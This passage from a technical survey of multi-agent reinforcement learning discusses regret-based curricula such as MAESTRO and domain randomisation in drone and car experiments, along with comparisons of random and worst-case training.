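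Nobody knows the best possible return in a random environment, so the program has to estimate regret. In LaserTag, where two players try to tag each other in a maze, it compares the highest return seen so far in that maze with the return the agent's value network predicts. Some random mazes keep the players completely apart, so both always score zero. True regret in these mazes is zero, and a good estimate would keep them out of the curriculum.

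Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods, pairing random or regret-selected environments with three ways of choosing opponents. They tested the agents on human-designed LaserTag levels and Formula 1 tracks, against opponents they had not faced in training. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games. In car racing, the methods that selected tracks by regret also beat those that drew them at random. MAESTRO even beat specialists trained only on the test level or track for the same number of updates.

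In two-player zero-sum games, the agent is theoretically guaranteed to play a Nash equilibrium strategy in every environment that the curriculum still uses, provided that training reaches an equilibrium and both players see the full state. The experiments do not meet these conditions, because players see only part of the state. The car race is also not strictly zero-sum, because a driver who reaches a section of track second earns points without taking any from the leader.

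CEC and MAESTRO address different problems. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned, so clashing conventions do no harm. The challenge is to find opponents and environments that expose weaknesses. In a cooperative game, two excellent agents can fail because they learned different conventions. Samvelyan and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work. High regret might be a poor guide there, since it could result from a clash of conventions that more individual skill would not fix.

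### Randomised dynamics on physical robots

Most multi-agent studies never leave simulation because it is difficult to deploy and synchronise several robots, according to *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026). Geles and colleagues' drones are an exception. They raced in groups of up to four at speeds of up to 22 metres per second, with no further training after the simulator. During training, the following quantities varied:

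| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Thrust and torque coefficients, drag, inertia | ±10% |
| Mass | ±5% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | up to 40 ms |
| Starting position | ±0.5 m horizontally, ±0.3 m vertically |
| Starting tilt | ±20° |

These ranges are narrow but believable. The real drones weigh 220 g, give or take 3 g, and the training range extends 11 g in either direction. In races between two or three drones, every drone finished. With four, they completed 91% of the race on average, though this figure comes from only three races.

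Geles and colleagues report no run without randomisation, so the contribution of randomisation is unknown. They did test training without downwash, the turbulent air that a drone pushes beneath it. They flew two drones in circles, one half a metre below the other. A drone trained without simulated downwash held its height less well near the other drone, while one trained with it kept a steady height and sped up to escape the wake. Randomising the mass or drag of each drone separately would not have taught it to do this, because the disturbance exists only when another drone is nearby.

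Training can also vary the number of robots. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones to carry a shared load in teams of three, four or five, with the size chosen at random for each episode. It also draws the stiffness of the simulated tethers from between 0.05 and 0.30 newtons per metre, a range around the 0.18 calculated from pendulum physics.

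The best evidence comparing training with and without randomisation comes from *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins* (Samak, Samak and Krovi, 2024), in which four small cars learned to cross an intersection and two others learned to race. At the intersection, low randomisation changed surface friction by up to 0.1 and delayed messages between cars by up to 10 milliseconds. In the race, it moved the centre of mass by up to 5 cm and altered the stiffness of the suspension and tyres. High randomisation doubled these ranges. Both levels also added noise to the cars' observations and actions.

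| | None | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection: success rate | above 45% on average | up to 80% | up to 40% |
| Intersection: gap between simulation and reality | 9.4% | 4.1% | 33.9% |
| Race: win rate of each car | about 30–45% | about 35–47% | below 25% |
| Race: gap between simulation and reality | 6.9% | 2.9% | 9.0% |

A little randomisation improved performance but too much reduced it, as in the single-agent experiments. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 16 real-world runs per method and the published success rates mix averages with maxima. In the race, the difference between no randomisation and low randomisation could easily be due to chance. Only one car was physical at a time, and the others were simulated and linked to it, so the experiment tested real tyres and motors but not real encounters between cars.

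Randomisation did less well in a study with two physical ground vehicles. *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each method in ten real runs on each of four navigation tasks. If every run without a collision or timeout counts as a success, vehicles trained with randomised dynamics succeeded in 35% of runs overall and in none of the maze runs. Two methods that adapt to recent experience reached about 50%, and the paper's own method reached 90%.

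The vehicles trained with randomised dynamics moved only 13.4 cm when a full step in the simulator was 20 cm. Liu and colleagues suggest that randomisation can vary only the parameters a simulator already has, so it leaves out unmodelled effects. Their method varies the layouts instead of the physics. It uses a feedback controller to correct the length of each step (19.4 cm in the tests) and makes the vehicles wait for each other before acting. The controller and the waiting may explain much of the gain. Liu and colleagues do not report the randomisation ranges or include a run without randomisation, so poorly chosen ranges could also have contributed to the low score.

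### Random against worst-case training

Few studies compare random and worst-case training on the same multi-agent task. Worst-case training did better in both the warehouse and drone-landing experiments described earlier, although the drones clearly benefited only in the roughest seas. MAESTRO's experiments had similar results, but they select environments by regret, so they provide little evidence about training for the lowest return.

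All three comparisons used simulation, and none computed an exact worst case. The two cooperative experiments tested agents only with the teammates they had trained with, so nobody has shown whether worst-case training prepares a team for unfamiliar partners as well as training on varied layouts does. A direct test could train CEC's cooking agents on the kitchens where they score lowest instead of on random ones, then pair them with unfamiliar partners. The generator produces only solvable kitchens, so impossible ones would not distort the result.
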